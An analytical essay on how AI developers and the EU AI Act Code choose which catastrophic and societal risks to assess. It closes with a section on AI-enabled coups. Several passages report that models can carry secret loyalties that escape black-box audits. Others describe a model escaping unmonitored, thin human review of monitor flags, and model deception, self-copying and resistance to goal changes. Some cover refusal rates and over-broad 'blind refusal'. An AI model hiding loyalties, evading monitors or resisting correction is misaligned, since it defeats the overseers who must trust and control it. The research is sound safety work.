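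Models reach this threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also reach it if AI capabilities advance at twice the expected rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Twice the rate means two years of progress in one, so if computing power multiplied by efficiency normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. OpenAI treats progress at five times the 2024 pace as a sign of the same danger, so the two companies could see the same events and disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold.

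Anthropic says it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". The four thresholds are a minimum. Anthropic must also publish regular risk reports that explain how it decides which catastrophic risks to assess.

Google DeepMind's list is longer. METR's comparison of December 2025 shows it covering everything on OpenAI's tracked list, along with misalignment and harmful manipulation.

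| Domain | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | Covered |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | No threshold | Covered |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Covered |
| Autonomy or misalignment | Research Categories | Threshold for high-stakes settings | Covered |
| Manipulation | Left to other policies | No threshold | Covered |

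The most surprising omission from Anthropic's list is cyberattack, which nearly every other developer includes. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment until February 2026. Anthropic then removed them, along with nuclear and radiological risks, without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may now consider such risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

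Six months later, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Both companies limit their lists to the gravest harms but disagree about one of the most common domains, so a high bar for severity shortens a list without settling what goes on it.

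### The arguments for keeping the list short

One argument is that some mistakes cannot be corrected after the fact. If a model gives bad medical advice, its developer can learn of the problem, retrain the model and suspend users who abuse it. None of this helps once someone has released a dangerous virus. OpenAI acknowledges that past deployments reveal a lot about existing risks, but argues that new and severe ones may need strong safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". Testing before release is therefore most valuable for harms that are too severe to learn about through experience.

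This is a good reason to put irreversible harms on the list but a weaker reason to leave others off, because a developer can only correct harms it notices, and the correction may come too late for the first victims. A developer also has fewer chances to correct harms if it publishes the model's weights, the files needed to run it, because it can't take them back.

A short list also makes it easier for companies to commit to stopping development. OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards before it releases a model with High capability. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. Companies are unlikely to promise this for a loosely defined harm, and each extra domain adds another chance of stopping for a false alarm.

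Events in August 2026 give this argument some support. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cyberattack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 18, while smaller runs continued. A threshold written sixteen months earlier therefore seems to have contributed to a costly delay. But it is hard to tell how much the threshold mattered, because OpenAI gives two reasons for the delay: the August 7 determination and the Hugging Face break-in only weeks before.

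OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model got this far, but in August it was still planning the update. It said it needed a "broader approach", by which it mainly meant better monitoring, security and alignment during training, and it announced no new risk domains. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This condition would apply whichever domains the model is dangerous in, so OpenAI would no longer depend entirely on its short list to decide when to stop.

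Anthropic's experience suggests that a short list does not guarantee clear triggers. In February 2026, the company acknowledged that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed its then-current threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It has since revised the threshold's definition three times, most recently in July.

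The evidence on biological risk has been unclear too. Anthropic turned on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the biological and chemical risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account by Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy.

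Attaching heavy consequences to a finding can also bias the assessment. Under its old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down unilaterally if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think it made any unreasonable decisions. The rewritten policy replaces the general commitment to pause with a promise to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors.

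The worry that each added domain might force the company to halt is therefore much weaker for Anthropic. A developer could also promise to halt only for a few well-understood dangers and still test for others, with a lighter response such as publishing the results or monitoring use more closely.

### Whether a longer list dilutes attention

OpenAI sets a high bar so that severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. People who have to satisfy twenty requirements may do none of them well. Anthropic had a similar problem when its first policy required a full round of tests every three months. It found that this forced its teams to test often instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods, so it lengthened the interval to six months. Extra domains would also compete for those teams' time.

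Safeguards take even more work than tests. Karnofsky describes what it took to make Anthropic's models resist attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers built classifiers, separate systems that detect dangerous requests and answers. Other staff had to fit these into the company's products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partner companies to use the same protections. He doubts that Anthropic would have managed this without a policy that made it a public goal. Strong protection in a second domain would presumably take much of the same work again.

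But he is "pretty uncertain" whether the result was worth the effort. He also asks, without answering, whether strong resistance on a few topics is better than moderate resistance on many. The answer probably depends on the domain. Moderate resistance might deter many ordinary fraudsters, but a single determined group that gets past the safeguards could cause a biological catastrophe.

Concentrating on a few goals also has drawbacks. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's emphasis on preventing the theft of its models led it to neglect less glamorous security work that would have helped against many threats. Similarly, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous and, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist explained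 that the company had underestimated what the model could do. These cases concern security and monitoring, not risk domains, but a short list of domains could easily have the same effect, because staff have less reason to look at risks that are not on it.

The dilution argument is therefore strongest for expensive safeguards and studies with human participants, and much weaker for automated tests. Within its tracked domains, OpenAI already runs automated tests on every covered model and reserves what it calls "deep dives" for cases that need more evidence. It could screen for a wider set of dangers in a similar way.

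Supporters of a short list also say that companies can address harms left out of the framework in other ways. Anthropic and OpenAI both have usage policies for lesser harms, and Anthropic studies its models' effects on society. Both companies also handle legal duties separately. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published for this purpose in May 2026, explains that the company's safety framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law.

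These policies address real problems and are the better tool for some of them, since a company can often spot abuse by watching how people use its products. But a usage policy mostly limits what customers may do, and doesn't usually commit the company to delay a model that has become too capable. The argument works well for harms that a developer can handle by banning accounts or adjusting the model after release, but less well for a severe harm left off the list for some other reason.

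### How one failed criterion can exclude a severe harm

OpenAI tracks a domain only if it meets all five criteria, so a severe harm can miss the list. Suppose one danger could kill a million people but has no reliable test, while another could kill 5,000 and meets every criterion. OpenAI would track only the second. In 2025, OpenAI made nuclear weapons a Research Category instead of tracking them, even though few people would question their severity.

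Requiring a domain to meet all five criteria also makes OpenAI more likely to exclude it by mistake. Suppose each criterion has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a domain that belongs on the list, and the errors are independent. The domain would then have a 0.9^5, or about 59%, chance of passing all five, so OpenAI would wrongly exclude it about 41% of the time. The real error rates are unknown and the errors are probably not independent, but requiring more criteria will always tend to leave out more of the dangers that matter.

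Some of the conditions are hard to do without. A developer cannot design safeguards against a harm if nobody can describe how it would happen, and cannot tell when a model has crossed a threshold without some measurement. The requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable is easier to drop, because a company could still set thresholds and build safeguards for a harm that arrives slowly, and might have more time to get them right.

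The wording of this criterion leaves a lot to judgement. Asbestos has killed far more than thousands of people, mostly decades after they breathed in the fibres. Whether that harm can be remedied depends on whether the outcome is taken to be a worker's illness or the widespread use of asbestos. Nobody can undo the illness once the fibres have done their damage, but governments can ban asbestos, and many have. Gradual harms from AI could be just as ambiguous. A remedy may also be feasible at the start and almost impossible ten years later, once companies and governments depend on the technology that causes the harm.

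OpenAI interpreted the criterion broadly for AI self-improvement, which it tracks because the risk is "potentially irremediable". Many slow harms are also potentially irremediable. If that is enough to include self-improvement, OpenAI needs another reason to exclude them.

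## The case for including harms to rights and society

OpenAI's criteria exclude most slow or widely spread harms from its list, including discrimination, loss of privacy, much disinformation and gradual damage to democratic institutions. Many researchers, campaigners and legislators want developers to assess frontier models for these harms as well.

Advocates of including these harms nearly succeeded in Europe. In 2024 and 2025, independent experts drafted a code of practice to help developers comply with the EU AI Act. The first two drafts would have required every developer who signed the code to assess the risk of discrimination, but the final text did not.

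### Harms that already happen

Supporters of a wider list argue partly from evidence of harm. CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the digital rights organisation Center for Democracy and Technology, told the drafters that their first list favoured theoretical dangers over documented ones. It cited studies of racial bias in medical answers, race and gender bias in hiring, and prejudice against speakers of African American English. Models can also memorise and repeat personal data, and CDT Europe cited research showing that larger models memorise more.

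*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) gives sexual imagery as another example. People have used AI models to build apps that "undress" photographs of adults and children. Researchers also found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a well-known training dataset, which they could do only because the dataset was open. Most training data is private, so often only the developer can find and remove such material. This is a good reason to give developers some of the responsibility for preventing such harm, even when other people cause it.

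Existing harm is strong evidence that a risk is real, but a weaker reason to rank other risks lower. CDT Europe also wrote that there was no clear evidence that current or imminent models would add much to the risk of cyberattack or CBRN weapons, and it suggested ordering risks from least to most speculative. Less than two years later, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattack. Developers who followed the evidence of 2024 would have given cyberattack a low priority while models were approaching that threshold.

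### How small harms could add up to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that smaller harms can add up to a catastrophe. This challenges supporters of a short list who accept that these harms are real but say that none of them is catastrophic. The paper distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, wipes out humanity or permanently cripples it. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock, which a healthier society would have survived, causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission is minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

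The mechanism comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A small disturbance, such as a fault in one model, spreads to whatever depends on that model. Feedback can then amplify it, as when other systems build on the faulty output. Past a critical point, another small disturbance changes the whole system abruptly.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which fake content and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use insecure household devices to attack power grids, surveillance is nearly everywhere, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. A society might manage any one of these problems, but together they leave it fragile.

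*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is mainly about thresholds for individual models, but it reaches a similar view based on workshops with experts. It concludes that the most likely insidious risks come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical domains.

This is a serious objection to any severity bar that developers apply to one incident at a time, but it is less useful for deciding what to test. The 2040 scenario is a thought experiment with no probability attached, and it includes bioterrorism and attacks on infrastructure, which are already on most lists of risks to assess. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. Climate scientists can add up emissions in tonnes, but a biased loan decision and a faked video have no common unit. Each developer also contributes only part of the total. The accumulative argument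 therefore supports tracking AI's effects across society more than it supports another threshold for a single model.

### What a test of the model alone can miss

Many of these harms depend on how people use a model. If an employer uses one to sort job applications, evaluators can test it with pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. Whether a small gap does serious harm depends on facts outside the model, such as whether a person reviews the rejections and how many other employers use the same model. If most employers use it, the same applicants may be marked down at most of the places they apply.

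Sociotechnical evaluation tries to capture this by studying a model together with the people and institutions that use it. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe four levels at which harm can become systemic:

- **A single model:** many organisations rely on one model, so its errors appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at once.
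- **Several models:** models with similar training data fail in the same way, for example by making the same trades during a market panic.
- **A model and a platform:** a social network spreads what a model produces. Their example is Grok, which produced non-consensual intimate images at scale on X.
- **A model and an institution:** a police force uses a model that has learned from biased records, then sends officers to the same neighbourhoods as before.

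Testing one model before release can reveal a bias but not how far it will spread. This argument supports assessing harms to rights and society, but it also suggests that adding them to the usual tests would capture only part of the harm.

### Four versions of the EU Code

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A systemic risk, as the Act defines it, must meet three conditions:

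- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale to the products that other companies build on the models.

Fundamental rights include privacy, free expression and freedom from discrimination. Developers don't have to sign the Code of Practice, but regulators presume that those who follow it comply with the Act.

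The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) listed six systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. It said signatories "may" identify others, such as large-scale surveillance. The drafters had not decided what to do about AI-generated sexual imagery and asked for advice.

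CDT Europe wanted to add sexual imagery and privacy to the list of risks, and to remove "large-scale" and "illegal" from the entry on discrimination. It worried that "large-scale" could lead developers to neglect small minorities, and pointed out that it was unclear how discrimination law applied to these models.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December, cut the list to five by moving AI research under loss of human oversight. Discrimination stayed on the list, but the entry now covered only a model's own tendencies, not deliberate misuse. A new second tier contained risks that signatories had to consider, including privacy, surveillance, sexual imagery and accidents in critical infrastructure.

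This draft also gave the considerations behind the list. Some resemble OpenAI's criteria, such as how quickly a harm occurs and whether anyone can reverse it. The practical ones were whether major international frameworks recognised the risk and whether a developer could meaningfully assess it. Unlike OpenAI, the drafters did not say that a risk must satisfy all of them. In December 2024 they evidently thought discrimination satisfied the considerations well enough to stay on the list.

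The third draft, published three months later in March 2025, had four compulsory risks and put discrimination, privacy, sexual imagery and harm to democratic processes in an appendix of risks for "potential consideration". Signatories had to define levels of risk, including an unacceptable level, only for the four compulsory risks.

| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Discrimination | Privacy |
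|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | Compulsory | Optional |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | Compulsory | Signatories must consider it |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | Optional | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | Four, plus any others the signatory identifies | Signatories must consider it | Signatories must consider it |

Critics blamed lobbying. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues thought the process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". Two of them belonged to the working group on the Code, and the third, Laura Caroli, had helped write the Act as a parliamentary staffer. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, cite a campaign group's finding that industry had privileged access to meetings with the European Commission, and report that the US administration tried to influence the text.

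This shows that companies and the US government applied pressure, but not that the pressure caused this change. The evidence that companies' own lists influenced the Code is more direct. *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter from more than a dozen organisations and experts, quotes the drafters' explanation that they wanted to make compliance easy by using an approach that "many companies are already using". The letter points out that only one of the company frameworks the drafters cited seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material, so regulators who copy companies' lists also copy their omissions.

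Some critics wanted a longer list, but Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) objected that the third draft enshrined two of the "most problematic" categories of systemic risk.

### Whether a systemic risk must come from advanced capabilities

The drafters' main legal argument was that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Weaker models also discriminate and leak personal data, so on this view these risks don't qualify as systemic.

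The legislators who had negotiated the Act disagreed and wrote to the Commission. They argued, in Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues' summary, that a systemic risk can also result simply from a model being very widely adopted. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) adds that the Act's explanatory text gives harmful bias and loss of privacy as examples of systemic risk. Other researchers had read the Act in the same way. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) sorts the Act's systemic risks into four categories, two of which are harmful bias and discrimination, and damage to democratic processes.

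Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of "specific". If it applies to a whole category of risk, such as cyberattack, it excludes far too much, because older models already posed some risk in most categories. If it means only that the risk comes from something advanced models can do, even if older ones can do it too, then the ability to write text is enough and discrimination qualifies. They would prefer this second reading, but they conclude that the Act best supports a middle one, under which a risk counts if it is significantly greater with the most advanced models than with others. Because they want a wider list themselves, their conclusion is fairly good evidence that the drafters' position was legally reasonable.

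Even on that reading, some harms to rights might qualify. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Larger models have also been found to memorise more of their training data, which suggests that privacy risks increase with size too. Both studies are several years old, and developers have changed their training methods since. Someone would need to repeat them on current models to know whether the most advanced ones are still worse.

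Hacker and colleagues point out that, under the rule, a model can stop counting as systemically risky when better models appear, even if just as many people use it and it does just as much harm.

### What signatories must assess now

The final text, published in July 2025, is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Every signatory must assess four specified risks:

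- **CBRN:** enabling accidents as well as deliberate attacks.
- **Loss of control:** including cases where a model deceives people, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

The last of these covers organised disinformation, but the word "strategic" seems to exclude false statements that a model makes by mistake.

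Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first list possible risks to the five areas in the Act's definition: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples, including discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. Signatories then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide whether it is systemic. If it is, they must write scenarios for it, run model evaluations and judge whether the risk is acceptable, as they must for the four specified risks.

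This is a firmer duty than "potential consideration". Only four systemic risks are compulsory from the start, so Torchio and Goodger overstate the change when they welcome the final text for no longer distinguishing between systemic risks. They still want the Commission to add discrimination at the next review, due by 2027. Hacker and colleagues call its absence part of a "fundamental rights gap" and doubt that developers will pay much attention to anything beyond the four.

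Samwald and colleagues kept the condition that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities and made it an essential characteristic, while a wide reach only contributes to the case for including a risk. A developer can therefore consider discrimination, decide that older models are just as biased, and exclude it from its assessment. The developer makes that judgement itself, although it sends its reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

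Outsiders can't easily tell whether any signatory has added a fifth risk, because signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only in limited circumstances, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Among the published frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, only Cohere's and Nvidia's covered discrimination. At least one framework already addressed such harms before the Code was final, so the Code may not have led any company to add them. A company could also have identified a fifth risk in a report that only the AI Office has seen.

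The AI Office has had little time to challenge companies' choices. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could not begin enforcing these rules until August 2026.

### Whether other laws already cover these harms

The drafters also argued that other laws deal with these risks better. Besides the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, they named the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the most powerful technology companies.

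This argument has some merit. *It's complicated* (2025) finds that most of the AI Act's provisions on discrimination concern "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools. Providers of these systems will have to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. The provider of a hiring tool knows which job it is for and who will apply, while the developer of the underlying model usually doesn't.

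CDT goes through the laws and finds a gap in each:

- The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to finished systems, and many products built on a frontier model are not high-risk. Even when one is, its provider only has to deal with risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design or technical information, which may not include a bias in the model underneath.
- Under the GDPR, regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data, and developers have no settled list of precautions.
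- The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to rights, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act does not require any assessment of risks to rights.

The gaps matter most when a harm originates in training. A company that builds a hiring tool can't retrain someone else's model, and under the third draft it would not have learned how the developer had checked the training data for bias. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compares models to car engines. Regulators set safety standards for an engine instead of separately certifying every vehicle that uses it. The comparison is imperfect because a model's bias can vary a lot from one task to another, but regulators could ask both the developer and the hiring company to look for discrimination, just as they check a car's brakes as well as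 its engine.

The argument that other laws already cover these harms is more convincing for disinformation on a very large platform. The platform already has to assess risks to elections and public debate, and it can see how far a false story spreads. But Hacker and colleagues argue that the platform also needs to assess how an AI model built into it changes those risks.

### Whether capability tests are the right instrument

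Even where other laws leave a gap, a dangerous capability evaluation may be a poor way to fill it. Evaluators who test for help with weapons push a model to its limits, often with its refusals weakened, because one success could be enough for an attacker. Almost any language model can write a racist job reference if pushed that hard, so a test for discrimination needs to measure how the model treats people in ordinary use, when nobody is asking it to be unfair.

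The Code calls such tendencies propensities, and its list of them includes discriminatory bias and a tendency to "hallucinate", or state falsehoods. To measure one, evaluators need to give a model many ordinary requests and compare the results between groups, as with the pairs of job applications described above. They don't need a secure laboratory, and developers could automate many of these tests. When the drafters kept discrimination on the list in December 2024, they considered, among other things, whether developers could assess a risk. The claim that nobody can test for discrimination is therefore weak.

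Deciding how to respond to a bad result is harder. CDT wants developers to define an unacceptable level of risk to fundamental rights, beyond which they would not release a model. A developer could set such a limit for a narrow measure, such as the gap in scores between two groups of equally qualified applicants. But models will probably always have some bias, and the right response may be to retrain the model or keep it out of hiring rather than withhold it from everyone.

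CDT Europe itself raised a further problem with tests for disinformation. Somebody has to decide what counts as false or harmful, and people often disagree about this along political lines. Every election campaign tries to persuade voters, so if the definition is too broad, developers may train their models to avoid legitimate political speech.

Frontier assessment also misses harms from less advanced models. Hacker and colleagues note that people have made "nudified" images with ordinary image models, and no test of the most advanced systems would have prevented that. Grok, by contrast, is a leading developer's model that was built into a large social network, so a pre-release check of how easily users could make such images might have helped.

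Damage to democratic institutions is the hardest of these harms to assess before release. A developer can test whether its model gives accurate answers about how to vote, and after release it can monitor how many people ask. But it can't tell from its own data whether trust in elections is falling, or how much of any fall is due to its model rather than to competitors' models, social media or politicians. To find out, researchers would need data from several companies and several years of public surveys.

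## The case for assessing help with illegitimate seizures of power

Some researchers argue that developers should assess whether a frontier model could help a small group take control of a state in a coup, because the result could be as grave as anything on the standard list of risks. None of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 covers this risk. A coup involves particular people following a plan, so it is a more definite event than a gradual loss of trust in elections, which is hard to tie to any one model.

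The risk fits OpenAI's five criteria fairly well. OpenAI measures severity in deaths and economic damage, so a bloodless coup might not qualify by itself, but dictatorships have killed far more than the thousands of people OpenAI's threshold requires. The harm could be irremediable, since a regime that no longer needed its citizens' cooperation would be very hard to remove. Coups already happen without AI, so the harm is net new only if AI lets fewer people carry one out. The risk fits the measurability criterion least well, because test scores provide little information about who controls a model.

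### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

The main argument comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). Even dictators have always depended on other people. They need soldiers to fire when ordered and officials to carry out decrees, and any of these people can refuse, stall or warn someone. In August 1991, commanders of Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after three days. Plotters also have a coordination problem. An officer who joins a failing coup may go to prison or worse, so each officer wants to know what the others will do before choosing a side.

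AI could remove this check. If an AI system could do a soldier's or an official's job and obeyed whoever controlled it, the plotters would not need to win anyone over. They could also run as many copies of the system as their computers allowed.

No one has carried out a coup this way, and research on people who use AI to seek power is still largely theoretical, as Martorell, Brau and colleagues note in *PowerBench* (2026). Current models can't replace an infantry battalion, but they are replacing people, and fastest inside AI companies. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research report that AI agents led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues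 are worried about loss of control, but the figures also matter for seizures of power, because a developer's employees are among the people who might notice a plot or refuse to join it.

The two dangers are closely related. Davidson has pointed out that both arguments involve superhuman AI seizing power, either for itself or for a small group. A commenter on Davidson and colleagues' summary of the paper adds that a coup could make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to control it.

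### Three routes to a coup

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could help a small group take power. In one, AI systems are openly loyal to a leader. A president might replace civil servants with AI agents that follow the president's orders, and a general might similarly replace soldiers with autonomous weapons. Each step may look like an efficiency measure. *AI-enabled power grabs*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that such forces would lack an informal check on leaders, the possibility of mutiny. This route depends on the systems obeying unlawful orders.

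Secret loyalties are another route to an illegitimate seizure of power. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* says a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to the people who use or audit it. A model with a narrow loyalty might take one fixed action when it receives a specific secret signal. A model with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities to help the actor in every conversation and choose how to do so. If such a model worked in ministries, banks and the army, it could serve that actor in all of them at once.

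One public case looks a little like this. In July 2025, people found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended and said it arose from the model's knowledge of its own origins. The case shows that a widely used model can favour a particular person without its users being told, but it is not evidence that anyone planted a loyalty.

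The remaining route is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Developers use their best models internally before they release them, if they release them at all. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time. Someone who could redirect that many agents to hacking, propaganda and planning might gain an advantage nobody outside the company could match. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which follow any instruction, so a plotter with access to one would not have to get around refusals.

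### Testing whether a model helps with an unconstitutional plan

The simplest assessment is to ask a model for help and count how often it agrees. Hall did this with five leading models in March 2026 for *The Dictatorship Eval*. The 138 scenarios drew on the methods of past authoritarian regimes, and included building a system of mass surveillance and repression, spreading strategic disinformation, and searching a company's user data for its critics. Hall presented them at six levels of difficulty. The easiest was a blunt request, and the hardest was a routine coding task in software obviously built for repression.

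Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every blunt request, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. In the coding tasks, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for instance, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning the database's purpose. AI models graded the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human raters. Differences between developers seem to have persisted in a later run with 20 models, in which Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none, according to Live in the Future's blog post *The Alignment Tax*.

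The coding result is the most worrying, because sensible plotters would divide their work into ordinary tasks anyway. Hall also asks whether evaluators should treat an official or a technology executive as a normal user or a determined attacker. The second seems more realistic, since such people can hire experts to get around a model's safeguards.

Martorell and colleagues ran a larger test of a broader question, giving 24 models 576 requests for help with shifting power in settings from workplaces to governments. Models refused about 3% of requests in which the user gained power and nobody lost any, 15% of those in which someone else lost power but the user gained none, and 24% of those in which the user took power from someone else. For these power grabs, the refusal rate rose from 14% when the target was an individual to 41% when it was a society.

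Models therefore seem to treat taking power from a society as more serious. But they also refused 20% of control requests, which wouldn't have shifted anyone's power, and models that refused a lot of one kind of request tended to refuse a lot of the others, so a high refusal rate may partly reflect general caution. The requests also didn't specify a means of gaining power, so the test doesn't show whether a model would help with a plan that is clearly unconstitutional.

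Other tests cover related questions. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models using over 2,100 real influence operations linked to authoritarian states, and found that most would help at least some of the time. *AuAu* (2026) measures how authoritarian a model's own answers are, but a model that expresses democratic opinions could still help with authoritarian projects, such as by fixing a bug in a social credit database.

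### Who decides what is illegitimate

A refusal doesn't show that a model has judged a request to be illegitimate. Seth Lazar and his co-authors (2026) describe "blind refusal", in which models refuse to help people get around rules without considering whether the rules are defensible, even when the authority behind them is illegitimate. This could favour a dictator who rewrites the rules first over the dissidents who often have to break them.

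Hall sets out the case against training models to refuse anything that sounds authoritarian. A request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" might come from a city council or a secret police force, and the model often lacks the information to distinguish them. Elected governments and courts already decide what officials may do, and critics don't want private companies to overrule them. This disagreement became public in early 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew red lines around mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

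Developers do have some standards to work from. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It suggests asking about process (whether someone is gaining power by means widely recognised as fair), accountability (whether elections, courts and a free press still constrain that power) and transparency (whether the person is acting openly).

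Evaluators could turn such questions into matched pairs of requests. In one version, a government wants to postpone an election during a flood, with parliament's approval and under an emergency clause in the constitution. In the other, the president wants to postpone it by decree after the supreme court has forbidden it. A model that refuses both requests is being cautious, while one that helps with both is applying no standard. Such pairs would work for clear cases but would be less useful for cases like an elected majority lawfully adding its allies to a court, because people's views on whether that is legitimate depend largely on their politics.

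Evaluators can also check whether a model treats different people consistently. Martorell and colleagues swapped the nationalities in their requests and found that models were slightly more willing to help reduce the power of people from the US and its allies than of people from China and its allies. The bias was small, with refusal rates differing by at most 1.7 percentage points. Consistency alone doesn't show that a standard is right, but evaluators can measure it without settling what counts as legitimate.

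This is less of a problem for secret loyalties. A model that secretly works for a politician is deceiving the people who rely on it, and auditors can agree on that whatever they think of the politician.

### Looking for hidden loyalties

Researchers have begun to test whether auditors could find such a loyalty. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to favour a particular politician. The models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action on the politician's behalf in certain conversations, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty by questioning the models and using other methods that rely only on a model's outputs. They varied across trials how much information the auditor had.

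Direct questioning and similar methods found nothing when the auditors didn't know which politician the model favoured, and an automated auditing agent could not reliably tell the altered models from normal ones. Knowing the politician helped, but the methods still usually failed. Checking the training data worked better, though it became less precise as the share of harmful examples fell. These models were much smaller than frontier models and had only a narrow loyalty. The results are therefore good evidence that questioning a model and finding nothing does little to show that it has no such loyalty, but weaker evidence about what auditors could find in a frontier model if they also had access to its internal workings.

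Auditors are better at detecting a planted loyalty when they know whom it might serve, so the research agenda calls for tests aimed at specific beneficiaries. Evaluators would list people and organisations with the motive and means to plant a loyalty in the model, such as governments, companies and the developer's own executives. They would then put the model in situations where those interests were at stake and compare its behaviour with its behaviour in matched controls. For example, they might ask it to investigate evidence of fraud by its developer's chief executive, then give it identical evidence about the head of an unrelated company.

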